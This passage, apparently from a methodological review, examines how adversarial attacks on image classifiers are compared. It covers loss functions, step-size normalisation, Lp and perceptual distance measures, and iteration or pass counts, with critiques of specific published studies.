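|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) | 4.2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.5 |
| Euclidean length | (0.93, 0.31, 0.15, 0.15) | 6.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 5.0 |
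| Largest change | (1.00, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17) | 7.0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10.0 |

The raw gradient gains more for a given sum or Euclidean length, and the signs gain more for a given largest change. The same holds for any gradient whose entries differ in size. Mura and colleagues use a general rule for the best step under each measure:

g′ = the v that maximises v · g, subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1

If the size of a perturbation is measured by its Euclidean length, the best step is the gradient divided by its length. If size is the largest change to any pixel, the best step is the signs of the gradient. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts all of the change into the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude. None of the four attacks used this last step.

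A ResNet-50 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. If the sizes of the changes to these values add up to 5, a sign step changes every value by 0.000033 and has a Euclidean length of 5/√150,528, or about 0.013, which is the shortest possible for that sum. A raw step with the same sum would have a length of about 0.016 if the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, and 0.13 if 1% of the values shared the change equally.

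The normaliser therefore puts the sign version at a disadvantage, which may be large. In the bell-curve case, a raw step raises the loss 1.57 times as much as a sign step with the same sum. If the entries follow a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones, the ratio is 2. The measured iteration ratio was 116 to 55, or 2.1. Normalising by the sum could thus account for most of the gap, but checking this would require the actual gradients.

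If the steps had equal Euclidean length, the raw gradient's advantage would fall to a factor of about 1.25 in the bell-curve case and 1.41 in the Laplace case. Cross-entropy would probably still beat its sign version, but by less. If the largest change to any pixel were equal instead, the sign version would probably win. The largest of 150,528 gradient entries on a bell curve is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so a raw step would change most pixels very little, and a sign step would gain about 3.6 times as much.

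According to the paper's abstract, the iterative sign attack was the worst of those tested when compared by iterations at equal perturbation. That may be correct if perturbation is measured as a sum over pixels, but sign steps come from attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and under that limit they are the steepest steps available. A defensible choice is to measure step size with the same distance measure used for the finished image.

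### Fifteen times the step, two-thirds of the iterations

The sign results are also inconsistent. In the equal-multiplier run, α = 0.0005, so the changes in one sign step add up to 150,528 × 0.0005, or about 75. In the equal-perturbation run, they add up to 5. Both runs compute the direction with the same formula, so the only intended difference is that the equal-multiplier steps are 15 times longer. If the path is fairly straight, the average number of iterations should fall from 116 to about 8, but it fell only to 80.

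An ordinary image file stores brightness in levels of 1/255. No pixel's brightness can have changed by more than about 1 level after 116 steps in the equal-perturbation run, compared with about 10 levels after 80 steps in the equal-multiplier run.

Ozbulak and colleagues don't explain this in the paper or its supplement, and the obvious explanations don't fully account for it:

- **Overshooting:** Long steps can zigzag and partly cancel. But a step of 0.0005 is only about an eighth of a brightness level, which is small for this kind of attack.
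- **Pixel scale:** The paper puts pixel values between 0 and 1. If the program used another scale, it would affect both runs and leave the ratio at 15.
- **Clipping:** The update stops pixels from going below 0 or above 1, which matters only for pixels that are already near those limits.
- **The sum in the normaliser:** The formula adds up over two indices, although a colour image has three dimensions. If the program rescaled each colour channel separately, the sign step in the equal-perturbation run would be three times larger. The ratio would still be 5.
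- **Unfinished runs:** The paper does not report how many images kept their label for all 250 iterations, or whether the averages include them. Leaving out slow images would lower the average in the equal-perturbation run. But if 80 ± 37 is right for the long steps and the counts follow a bell curve, only about 4% of images would finish within 250 of the short ones. The paper reports 1,000 adversarial examples for each attack.

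*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with sign steps of one brightness level, where the median image needed three steps. Covering the same distance would take about 24 steps of 0.0005. These attacks were untargeted and therefore easier, so the result doesn't establish which of the two figures is wrong. It does make overshooting less likely, because steps eight times longer than 0.0005 worked well.

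The ranking reverses between the two runs whether 116 or 80 is correct. If 116 is correct, the sign version should have needed about 8 iterations in the equal-multiplier run, where it was already the fastest. If 80 is correct, it should have needed about 1,200 in the equal-perturbation run, where it was already the slowest. However, the sizes of the gaps are not reliable.

### Tuning each loss separately

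A researcher can instead find the best step size for each loss and compare the losses at those step sizes. A poor step size can make a stronger attack look weaker. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity classifiers, which take tables of numbers instead of images. PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method, but PGD with a step size of 0.05 or more was stronger.

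One cause of such failures is a step size too small for the attack to use its full budget. An attack that takes k sign steps of size α can move each value by at most kα. In Ozbulak and colleagues' equal-perturbation run, this hidden limit meant that no pixel could move by more than about 2.1 brightness levels in 250 sign steps. The raw gradients had no such limit on a single pixel.

To tune the FMN attack, Mura and colleagues searched for a starting step size between 8/255 and 10, together with settings such as momentum. The first 8 of the 32 trials covered the range roughly evenly. For each of the other 24, they chose the settings using a statistical model of the results so far. They tuned the attack on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and ran the final test on 1,000 others, so it could not benefit from settings that happened to suit the test images.

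On one WideResNet-28-10, with the same optimiser and schedule, the search selected a starting step of 0.30 for DLR and 0.039 for cross-entropy, although the median distances differed by only 0.4%. The steps are not directly comparable because the other settings also differed, but the gap between them is a reason not to assume that one step size suits both losses.

Tuning also mattered more than the loss where their effects can be compared. On three models, the margin loss and DLR both reached the top three with the optimiser and schedule of the original FMN, which uses the margin loss. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

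| Model | Margin, default FMN | Margin, tuned | DLR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.2% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

Tuning FMN with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from a change in the update rule, because the original FMN divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and the tuned version takes its sign. Replacing the tuned margin loss with tuned DLR lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.3 to 1.3 points. On the WideResNet-106-16, the differences were too small to rank the two losses. The margin loss had the slightly smaller median distance on the tuning images, and DLR fooled the model on four more of the 1,000 test images.

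That near-tie also shows that an equal number of trials does not guarantee equal tuning. The search chose a starting step of 8/255 (0.031373) for DLR, the lowest value allowed, so a smaller step might have worked better. For the margin loss, it chose 0.063, well inside the range. Five of the 27 best configurations for CIFAR-10 ended at the same lower limit. When a search selects a value at the limit of its range, researchers should widen the range and rerun the search before comparing the losses.

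Mura and colleagues suggest that DLR did well because its denominator keeps the size of the gradient similar across models, which makes the step size easier to tune. This can't be the main reason in their experiments. They limited the largest change to any pixel, so for every loss their attack used only the signs of the gradient, not its size. Any advantage more likely came from the direction of DLR's gradient.

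The main drawback of tuning is the time it takes. On a batch of 128 images, one FMN attack took 7.5 seconds and a full search took 263 seconds, about 35 times as long. The search must also be repeated for each new model.

### Step sizes that change during the run

A large step moves quickly at the start but can jump back and forth across a good solution later. Many attacks therefore reduce the step as they go. The cosine schedule, one of the two that Mura and colleagues tested, sets the step at iteration k of K to

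αₖ = (α₀ / 2)(1 + cos(πk / K))

which falls smoothly from α₀ to zero. The other schedule cuts the step whenever the loss on an image stops improving.

APGD, from Croce and Hein, needs no chosen step size. It starts at 2ε, twice the distance budget, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these is true:

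1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the previous checkpoint, and it has found no higher loss since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step starts at 16/255, or 16 brightness levels, and could end at 1/16 of a level if every checkpoint halved it. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

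APGD's step-size rule gives each loss its own sequence of steps without manual tuning. Both of the rule's tests depend only on whether one loss value is higher than another, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't affect them. The two-class equivalence of cross-entropy and the margin loss therefore holds under APGD too. Momentum doesn't break it, because APGD's momentum adds up movements of the image, not gradients.

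With more classes, APGD can halve the step size at different times for different losses. Comparing two losses under APGD then also compares the step sequences they produce. This is a reasonable way to define a loss's performance, but it no longer isolates the effect of the gradient's direction.

Step schedules also affect measurements of speed. At iteration 50, a cosine schedule has cut the step size by half if the run lasts 100 iterations, and by less than 1% if it lasts 1,000. Similarly, Croce and Hein found that APGD increased the loss more slowly when given more iterations, but ended at a higher value. The number of iterations before an image changes label is therefore comparable between two losses only if their runs have the same planned length.

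In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models whose defences interfere with gradients, where the very large step of 2ε worked best.

Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage over PGD. With a fixed step and no momentum, a sign attack that returns to an earlier image repeats the same loop for the rest of the run. They argue that Croce and Hein's comparison was unfair to PGD, which could have used those iterations to restart from a new random point. In their tests, though, restarting after a loop lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

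Doldo and colleagues also compared a fixed step of ε/4 with APGD, using cross-entropy on seven defended CIFAR models with 500 iterations per image. APGD was stronger on two models, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. The fixed step was stronger on five, by 0.2 points on one and by 7 to 11 points on the other four. Gaps that large are surprising, because APGD was ahead by less than one point on average in Croce and Hein's tests with the same loss. Doldo and colleagues don't explain the large gaps, which could come from a problem in the APGD runs. The smaller differences are more believable and suggest that a well-chosen fixed step can compete with an adaptive one.

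A step of ε/4 has become a common choice, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it for PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's grid gives some support for using it with all three losses, at least for sign steps with momentum. But they tried only three sizes there, so the best size for each loss may still differ.

### Separating direction from length

Minimum-norm attacks have to control both the length of each step and the size of the whole perturbation. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the size of the loss gradient affects both, because the attack adds the loss to the distance. DDN (decoupling direction and norm, 2019) and the later FMN avoid this. FMN rescales the gradient to a fixed length, multiplies it by a step size from a schedule, and separately adjusts its budget for the whole perturbation.

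With plain gradient steps and a preset schedule, the loss affects only the direction of each step. Attacks using different losses start with the same step size and shrink the perturbation by the same rule, whatever the scale of the gradients. Such attacks are therefore well suited to comparing directions, provided that the researcher tries several step sizes for each loss.

Rescaling is also common among the strongest attacks. In their benchmark, Cinà and colleagues observed that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or project it to a fixed size, and that none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step. This doesn't prove that either feature causes the good results, because the attacks differ in many other ways and the benchmark ran them with default settings. The evidence for changing the step during the run is weaker than the evidence for rescaling. With a limit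 on the largest change to any pixel, the basic iterative method, which takes sign steps of constant size, came third on CIFAR-10 and fourth on ImageNet, where it ranked above one version of APGD.

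## Distance: how the size of a perturbation is measured

The distance measure affects which step is steepest, and it also decides how large the finished perturbation is. Nearly all comparisons of attacks use one of four measures. For a perturbation δ with n values:

- **L0** is the number of values that changed.
- **L1** is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- **L2** is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²).
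- **L∞** is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

Suppose two attacks on a four-pixel image produce the perturbations A = (0.4, −0.3, 0, 0) and B = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A is smaller under L0 and L1, and B is smaller under L2 and L∞. The order can also reverse between real images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists pairs of MNIST digits that are unusually close together. A 3 and a 7 differ in 63 pixels, with an L1 distance of 35.0 and an L2 distance of 4.86. A 7 and a 9 differ in 91 pixels, but their L1 distance is only 19.9 and their L2 distance is 3.21.

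L0 can be counted in two ways for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while JSMA, an older attack that alters a few pixels at a time, counts each colour value separately. For the same image, JSMA's count can be three times as large.

### Converting one norm into another

The norms limit each other. For any perturbation with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

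If a perturbation changes exactly s values, all by the same amount a, its Lp distance is a · s^(1/p). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and an L1 distance of up to 96.4.

Attacks that step along the sign of the gradient come close to these limits. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) lists the distances for a few attacked CIFAR-10 images. One image, attacked with the fast gradient sign method, has an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L1 distance of 91.9 and an L2 distance of 1.66. The largest possible L1 and L2 distances for that L∞ distance are 92.2 and 1.66.

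Conversion in the other direction is much looser. An L2 budget of 1.74 allows a change of 8/255 everywhere, but it also allows one colour pixel to change from black to white, an L2 distance of √3, or 1.73. So a result under an L∞ budget is weak evidence about robustness under the L2 budget that contains it.

### Ranking an attack by the wrong norm

In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment, the order of two attacks depends on the norm, as the geometry of sign steps would suggest. When every step had the same L1 size, raw cross-entropy changed the label with the smallest average L2 distance of the four attacks, but the sign version of cross-entropy had much smaller L∞ distances than the others.

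A perturbation may be large under any distance that the attack does not take into account. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much this matters for attacks with an L1 budget, which tend to change a few values a lot. They kept the L1 budget, capped the change to any single value, and tightened the cap until the attack lost more than 5% of its original success rate.

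On undefended models, all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset tolerated a cap of 32/255 or lower. The median combination kept 97% of its success rate while its typical largest change fell by 80%. To check that the capped attacks weren't simply using less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues reran one attack without the cap, at the L1 distance the capped version had reached on the same image. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance was 0.457 (about 117 brightness levels) without the cap and 0.016 (about 4 levels) with it.

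Someone who ranked L1 attacks by L∞ would thus mostly be measuring a property that the attacks could have changed at little cost. (This doesn't hold for every model. On two models trained to resist L∞ attacks, one of the L1 attacks lost more than 5% of its success rate under every cap.)

Trimming a finished perturbation to fit another norm is also an unfair test, so an attack that has to meet an L∞ limit needs to run under that limit from the start. On CIFAR-10, an L1 version of FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images when it was kept within an L∞ cap of 16/255 at every step. When the study instead clipped the attack's finished perturbations to that cap, 3.8% of them still fooled the classifier.

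The limit also changes how well the search works. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a limit and on 78.8% with a limit of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the attack without a limit must have missed many successful perturbations. A loss may also look weak under one norm because the search was poor.

Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each norm because ordinary gradient descent doesn't suit all of them. L0 has no useful gradient, so their L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributes little. L∞ depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent can oscillate, reducing one change while another grows. Their L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and multiplies the threshold by 0.9 whenever all changes fit below it. All three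 attacks use the margin loss, but because they differ in other ways, results for that loss under L2 may not carry over to L0 or L∞.

### Which image to measure

An attack run produces a sequence of images, and a study could report the distance of the first misclassified image, the closest misclassified image, or the last image in the sequence. This choice can make losses appear to differ when they do not.

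In the cat-and-dog example with raw gradients, the margin loss ended at an L2 distance of 0.45 and cross-entropy at 0.35. Both followed the same line, which crosses the decision boundary at a distance of 0.7/√5, or about 0.31, so the two results differ only because the losses overshot the boundary by different amounts. An attacker can remove the overshoot by bisection, which tests the image halfway between the original and the mislabelled image, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten tests would bring both distances to within 0.0005 of the crossing distance, and each test needs one forward pass and no gradients. On a real network, where the losses take different paths, bisection still never increases the distance.

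Measuring the perturbation in the last image of a run penalises any loss that keeps enlarging it after the attack has succeeded. The logit loss, for example, has no limit like the margin loss's κ, so its perturbation may keep growing until it reaches the cap. The measured distance then depends on how long the run lasted.

For a minimum-norm attack, the natural image to measure is the closest successful one, because the attack is designed to find it. For a fixed-budget attack, the distance is not very informative, because the attack gains nothing by staying far below its budget. Ozbulak and colleagues used fixed-length steps with no distance term and measured each image when the prediction first changed to the target. This avoids the problem with the last image. The overshoot was probably minor, because each run took dozens of small steps.

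### Distance from the original or length of the path

The distance between the original and the final image can be much smaller than the sum of the steps between them:

‖x_N − x₀‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖x_N − x_(N−1)‖

The size of a perturbation is measured by the distance between the original image and the final one, because only the final image reaches the classifier under attack. For example, a pixel that moves by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 ends 0.2 from where it began, so its perturbation is 0.2. The total distance it travelled, 0.6, is closer to a measure of effort.

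Ozbulak and colleagues report a "total added perturbation" for each loss. The term is ambiguous, but it can't mean the L1 length of the path. In the equal-perturbation run, each step had an L1 size of 5, so the average path had an L1 length of about 400 for the logit loss (80 steps) and 475 for the margin loss (95 steps). Yet the paper reports a smaller total for the margin loss.

The paper reports totals in L2 and L∞ without a formula. The L2 totals could be sums of step lengths, because steps of equal L1 size can have different L2 lengths. The more natural reading is that each total is the distance between the original image and the image when its label first changes, which is also how the paper defines distance when it describes the attacks. If that is right, the margin loss took more steps than the other loss but ended closer to the original image, either because more of its steps cancelled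 out or because it spread the change more evenly over the pixels.

### Pixel scale, clipping and rounding

Carlini and Wagner measure distances with pixel values between 0 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances are 255 times larger, and L0 stays the same. Many classifiers also rescale each colour channel before the first layer, and measuring distance after that step gives different values. Shirian and colleagues avoid this by treating the rescaling as part of the classifier.

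Image size also matters, because the same L2 distance means a smaller change per value in a larger image. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with the easiest wrong class as the target, the average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.32 on ImageNet, a ratio of about four to one. An MNIST digit has 784 values, while their 299 × 299 colour ImageNet images had 268,203. Dividing each distance by √n, where n is the number of values, gives the root-mean-square change per value. This is about 12 brightness levels on MNIST and 0.16 of a level on ImageNet, a ratio of almost eighty to one.

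Clipping can make the actual change to an image differ from the step an attack computes. A black pixel can't get darker, for example, so researchers have to measure the distance between the original and clipped images rather than add up the computed steps.

Rounding can undo an attack. Saving an image in whole brightness levels can move each value by up to half a level, which over 268,203 values can add up to an L2 distance of 1.02. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations on ImageNet with random targets had an average L2 distance of 0.96. So they rounded every image and, when rounding made an attack fail, repaired it by changing one value at a time. The repair never failed, and they calculated their success rates only from rounded images.

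Rounding also sets a minimum for L∞, since the smallest possible change is 1/255, or 0.0039. In the untargeted ImageNet test, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version all had an average distance of 0.004. This classifier is so easy to fool that L∞ distance can't distinguish the three attacks, even if they differ in strength.

Ozbulak and colleagues don't mention rounding. In their equal-perturbation run, a sign step changed each value by only 0.000033. If that figure is right, every image that changed label within 59 sign steps would round back to the original. Given the reported spread of step counts, that would be roughly one image in seven.

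### Seven losses ranked by L2 distance

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison of seven losses is an early and influential ranking by distance. It used 1,000 random cases on small undefended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each case, the attack used binary search to try 20 values of c, the weight of the loss relative to the distance, and ran 10,000 iterations with each value. Because it allowed up to 200,000 iterations per case, the test measured how small a perturbation the attack could find with each loss and took almost no account of speed.

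The table shows the average L2 distance and, in brackets, the success rate for random targets on MNIST. The columns are three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1. In the formulas, z_k and p_k are the highest logit and probability among the other classes, m⁺ means max(m, 0), and softplus(m) = log(1 + eᵐ) is a smooth version of m⁺. The formulas leave out added constants.

| Loss to minimise | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
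|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| (p_k − p_t)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| softplus(p_k − p_t) | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Second log loss | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Margin, (z_k − z_t)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| softplus(z_k − z_t) | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

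Because the averages leave out failed attacks, they don't fully support the paper's claim that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven losses. With the change of variables, cross-entropy does have the largest average, but the three losses built directly on probabilities failed on about half of the images. With either form of clipping, those three also have much larger averages than cross-entropy. It is fairer to say that cross-entropy always succeeded but needed 21% to 27% more distance than the margin loss, while those three often failed.

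The paper prints the second log loss as −log(2p_t − 2), which is undefined because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. The intended formula may have been −log(2p_t), which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and so has the same gradient. But the second log loss had an average distance of 3.58, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. The constant could matter if the program used the value of the loss to decide whether an attack had succeeded, because a stricter test would require a larger perturbation. Either way, the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss may not come from their gradients alone.

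The margin loss, its smooth version and the second log loss are within about 3% of each other in every column. The published table has no standard deviations, so there is little basis for choosing among them. According to the paper, the order of the losses was the same on CIFAR-10. These results apply only to L2.

### Distance and what people see

Researchers originally limited perturbations so that people wouldn't notice them, but Lp norms are a poor measure of what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation produces a large Lp distance although people barely notice it. A change that people do notice can also have a small Lp distance. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found that people could classify small images differently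 even when the perturbations were the same size under L0, L2 or L∞.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues objected in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) that people notice a change well before it alters what they think the image shows. They also wanted a test that covers every value of p. Their participants increased a perturbation level by level and stopped when they could just see it. The researchers used three photographs and ten kinds of perturbation, and kept the results of 42 of 68 participants after attention checks.

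The decisive comparison used two perturbations of a photograph of a cat. One changed the red value of 288 random pixels, and the other changed 288 red values around the eyes. If both change every value by a, both have an Lp distance of a · 288^(1/p) for every p. So if any Lp norm matched perception, people would notice both at the same a. The median participant noticed the random changes at a = 62 brightness levels and the changes around the eyes at a = 37. Structural similarity, described below, and distances between a network's internal features also failed to fit the data. The L3 norm, which attacks rarely use, fit most closely.

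Other experiments from 2019 support this finding. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, 20 observers picked the images closest to an original, and their ranking differed from the L1 ranking. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images that researchers could use to test fifteen possible replacements for Lp norms.

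The objection limits what we can conclude from a smaller distance when comparing losses. If two attacks both minimise L2, the loss that gives the smaller L2 distance works better for that problem, whether or not people can see the result. But the smaller distance doesn't show that its perturbations are harder to notice. Carlini and Wagner don't claim that any of their three norms is the right one for perception.

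Two perceptual scores appear most often as alternatives. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of images x and y through their means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_xy:

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained image classifier and adds up the squared differences between the two sets of internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS based on the AlexNet network had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed attacks of several types. This correlation is compatible with Sen and colleagues' negative result, because a score can rise with visibility across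 types of attack and still be inaccurate for particular pairs of images.

LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial attacks fool, so attacks may distort its scores too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too small to see often reversed which of two images a perceptual score rated as more similar to a third, while human opinion stayed the same. That study attacked the scores on purpose, whereas appliedAI, a German AI organisation, tested whether ordinary attacks on a classifier distort LPIPS by accident.

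The test took perturbations that PGD had made against a VGG network, an older image classifier, and added them to other images at random. These mismatched perturbations looked similar to the originals but fooled the classifier on only 7% of images, compared with 99% for the originals. If LPIPS measured only visible change, both groups should have scored about the same, but LPIPS based on VGG scored the adversarial images as clearly more distant. The gap between the two distributions was 0.181 with VGG and 0.005 with AlexNet. Switching to AlexNet didn't help with attacks that limit how far brightness moves across the image, because they distorted that version of LPIPS too.

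A loss that fools the classifier more thoroughly could therefore get a worse LPIPS score for a change that is no easier to see. Anyone who reports LPIPS alongside a norm should at least base it on a different network from the one under attack and run the test with mismatched perturbations. Shirian and colleagues found that their cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance of one L1 attack by 68%, and they rightly present this as a lower score, not as proof that people would notice less.

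Using many measures at once doesn't remove the difficulty. Puccetti and colleagues asked whether a defence could be tested against fewer attacks if some produce similar perturbations. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two classifiers, and computed the four norms and eight image-quality measures for each result. They looked for groups of attacks with similar measurements, similar success rates and similar chances of being caught by two detectors. Only the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, which both work from predicted labels alone, were clearly grouped together on both classifiers. Puccetti and colleagues advise against using such measurements to decide which attacks to drop.

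The design may have made groups hard to find, because the settings of a single attack varied widely and could easily hide differences between attacks. Distance budgets for PGD, for example, ranged from 0.01 to 10, although no pixel can change by more than 1 on the usual scale. One of the printed examples also shows that tiny changes can inflate the L0 distance. For an image from JSMA, which is meant to alter few pixels, the L0 distance is 3,072, so every value changed. But the L1 distance is only 3.0, so at most 1,530 values can have changed by the half level needed to remain after rounding. At least half of the changes counted by L0 would therefore disappear when the image is saved.

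## Iterations to misclassification, the cap and unfinished runs

On an undefended classifier, most attacks succeed on nearly every image, so success rates do little to separate the losses. Researchers then often compare speed. The usual measure is iterations to misclassification, the number of the first iteration at which the image meets the success test:

T = the smallest n for which xₙ meets the test

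T depends on whether the test requires any wrong label, one target label, or the target label by a minimum lead. In the cat-and-dog example, any wrong label was enough, and T was 3 for the margin loss with sign steps of 0.1.

Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms use the same kind of measure. In *COCO*, a guide to a benchmarking platform, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) define runtime as the number of function evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a set target for the first time. They prefer this to comparing results after a fixed number of evaluations, because "seven times faster" has a clear meaning, while nobody knows in general how much harder it is to reach a value half as large. This argument is less relevant to someone testing a defence, who mainly needs to know whether an attack succeeds at all, however long it takes.

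### First success is not the end of the search

An attack often runs much longer than T. A minimum-norm attack continues after the first wrong label to shrink the perturbation, and a fixed-budget attack may continue until the loss stops changing.

*Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random targets, in three settings that used 27, 109 and 197 iterations on average. The attack succeeded on every image in all three settings, so the extra iterations only made the perturbations smaller, reducing the mean L2 distance from 3.22 to 2.46 to 1.88.

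These counts are totals for the whole search, which stops when the attack no longer improves. They can behave differently from T. When Zhang and colleagues raised κ, the lead that the target class must reach, from 0 to 25, the count in the fastest setting fell from 27 to 21. Raising κ with the other settings unchanged could not lower T, because the attack follows the same path until the lead reaches zero and only then has to go further.

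Step size sets a minimum for T. If the nearest adversarial image is at an L∞ distance of ε from the start, and a step changes each pixel by at most α, then

T ≥ ε / α

To move a pixel by 8/255, an attack needs at least 8 iterations with steps of 1/255 and at least 80 with steps a tenth as large, whichever loss it uses. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ran the basic iterative method for 40 steps of ε/40. A pixel could therefore reach the limit ε only at the last step, and only if every step moved it in the same direction. For PGD, which starts from a random point, they doubled the step size so that a pixel could cross the whole allowed range.

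The minimum also distorts ratios between iteration counts. If two losses take 30 and 40 iterations and the minimum is 28, the second takes a third more iterations in total but six times as many beyond the minimum (12 against 2). With much smaller steps, the minimum would make up an even larger share of both counts, and the losses could look almost equally fast.

### Iterations, passes and seconds

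The amount of work in an iteration varies between attacks. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues gave no iteration counts for two of the attacks they compared with their own, L-BFGS and the basic iterative method. L-BFGS runs a line search inside each iteration, so one iteration can involve many evaluations of the classifier. Their reason is weaker for the basic iterative method, which needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, as does Adam, the optimiser in their own attack. They added more hidden computation by rerunning the basic iterative method with larger and larger distance budgets until it succeeded on every image.

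Counting passes covers both cases. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack in AttackBench 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is 1,000 iterations for an attack that uses one of each. They put the classifier inside a wrapper that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's program keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the best image found so far, because some programs return only the last one.

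The number of passes per iteration can still depend on the implementation. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack that compute the gradients of the two logits separately. This takes two backward passes per iteration instead of one, so a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes allows about 667 iterations instead of 1,000. A single backward pass through the difference of the logits gives the same gradient, so the margin loss would look slower here because of the implementation.

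Time in seconds depends even more on the program. The next table uses AttackBench results on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit to compare the basic iterative method from Foolbox with PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, from AdvLib. Each used close to 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

| Attack | Seconds, batches of 128 images | Seconds, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 692 | 10.2 |
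| PDPGD | 285 | 12.4 |

The basic iterative method takes more than twice as long in the first column and is faster in the second. A likely reason is that AttackBench has to search for a separate distance budget for each image when it runs a fixed-budget attack, and only AdvLib can do this for a whole batch at once.

Hansen and colleagues count evaluations for much the same reason, since time also depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. If an algorithm's own calculations take up most of the running time, they suggest converting counts to time afterwards. This can matter for attacks too. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests under L0, two attacks made 913 and 999 forward passes but took 1,680 and 345 seconds respectively.

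Forward and backward passes should have separate columns, because a backward pass usually takes more computation. Another L0 attack in those tests made 928 forward passes and 44 backward passes. It used about half as many passes as the 345-second attack and finished in 76 seconds.

When researchers test several losses inside one attack, most of these problems disappear. Computing any of the four losses from the logits takes almost no time, so each iteration takes about the same time and iterations are a fair unit. But if a loss needs a separate search towards each wrong class, as in BETA or Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, the iteration count has to include all of the searches.

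### Costs outside the main loop

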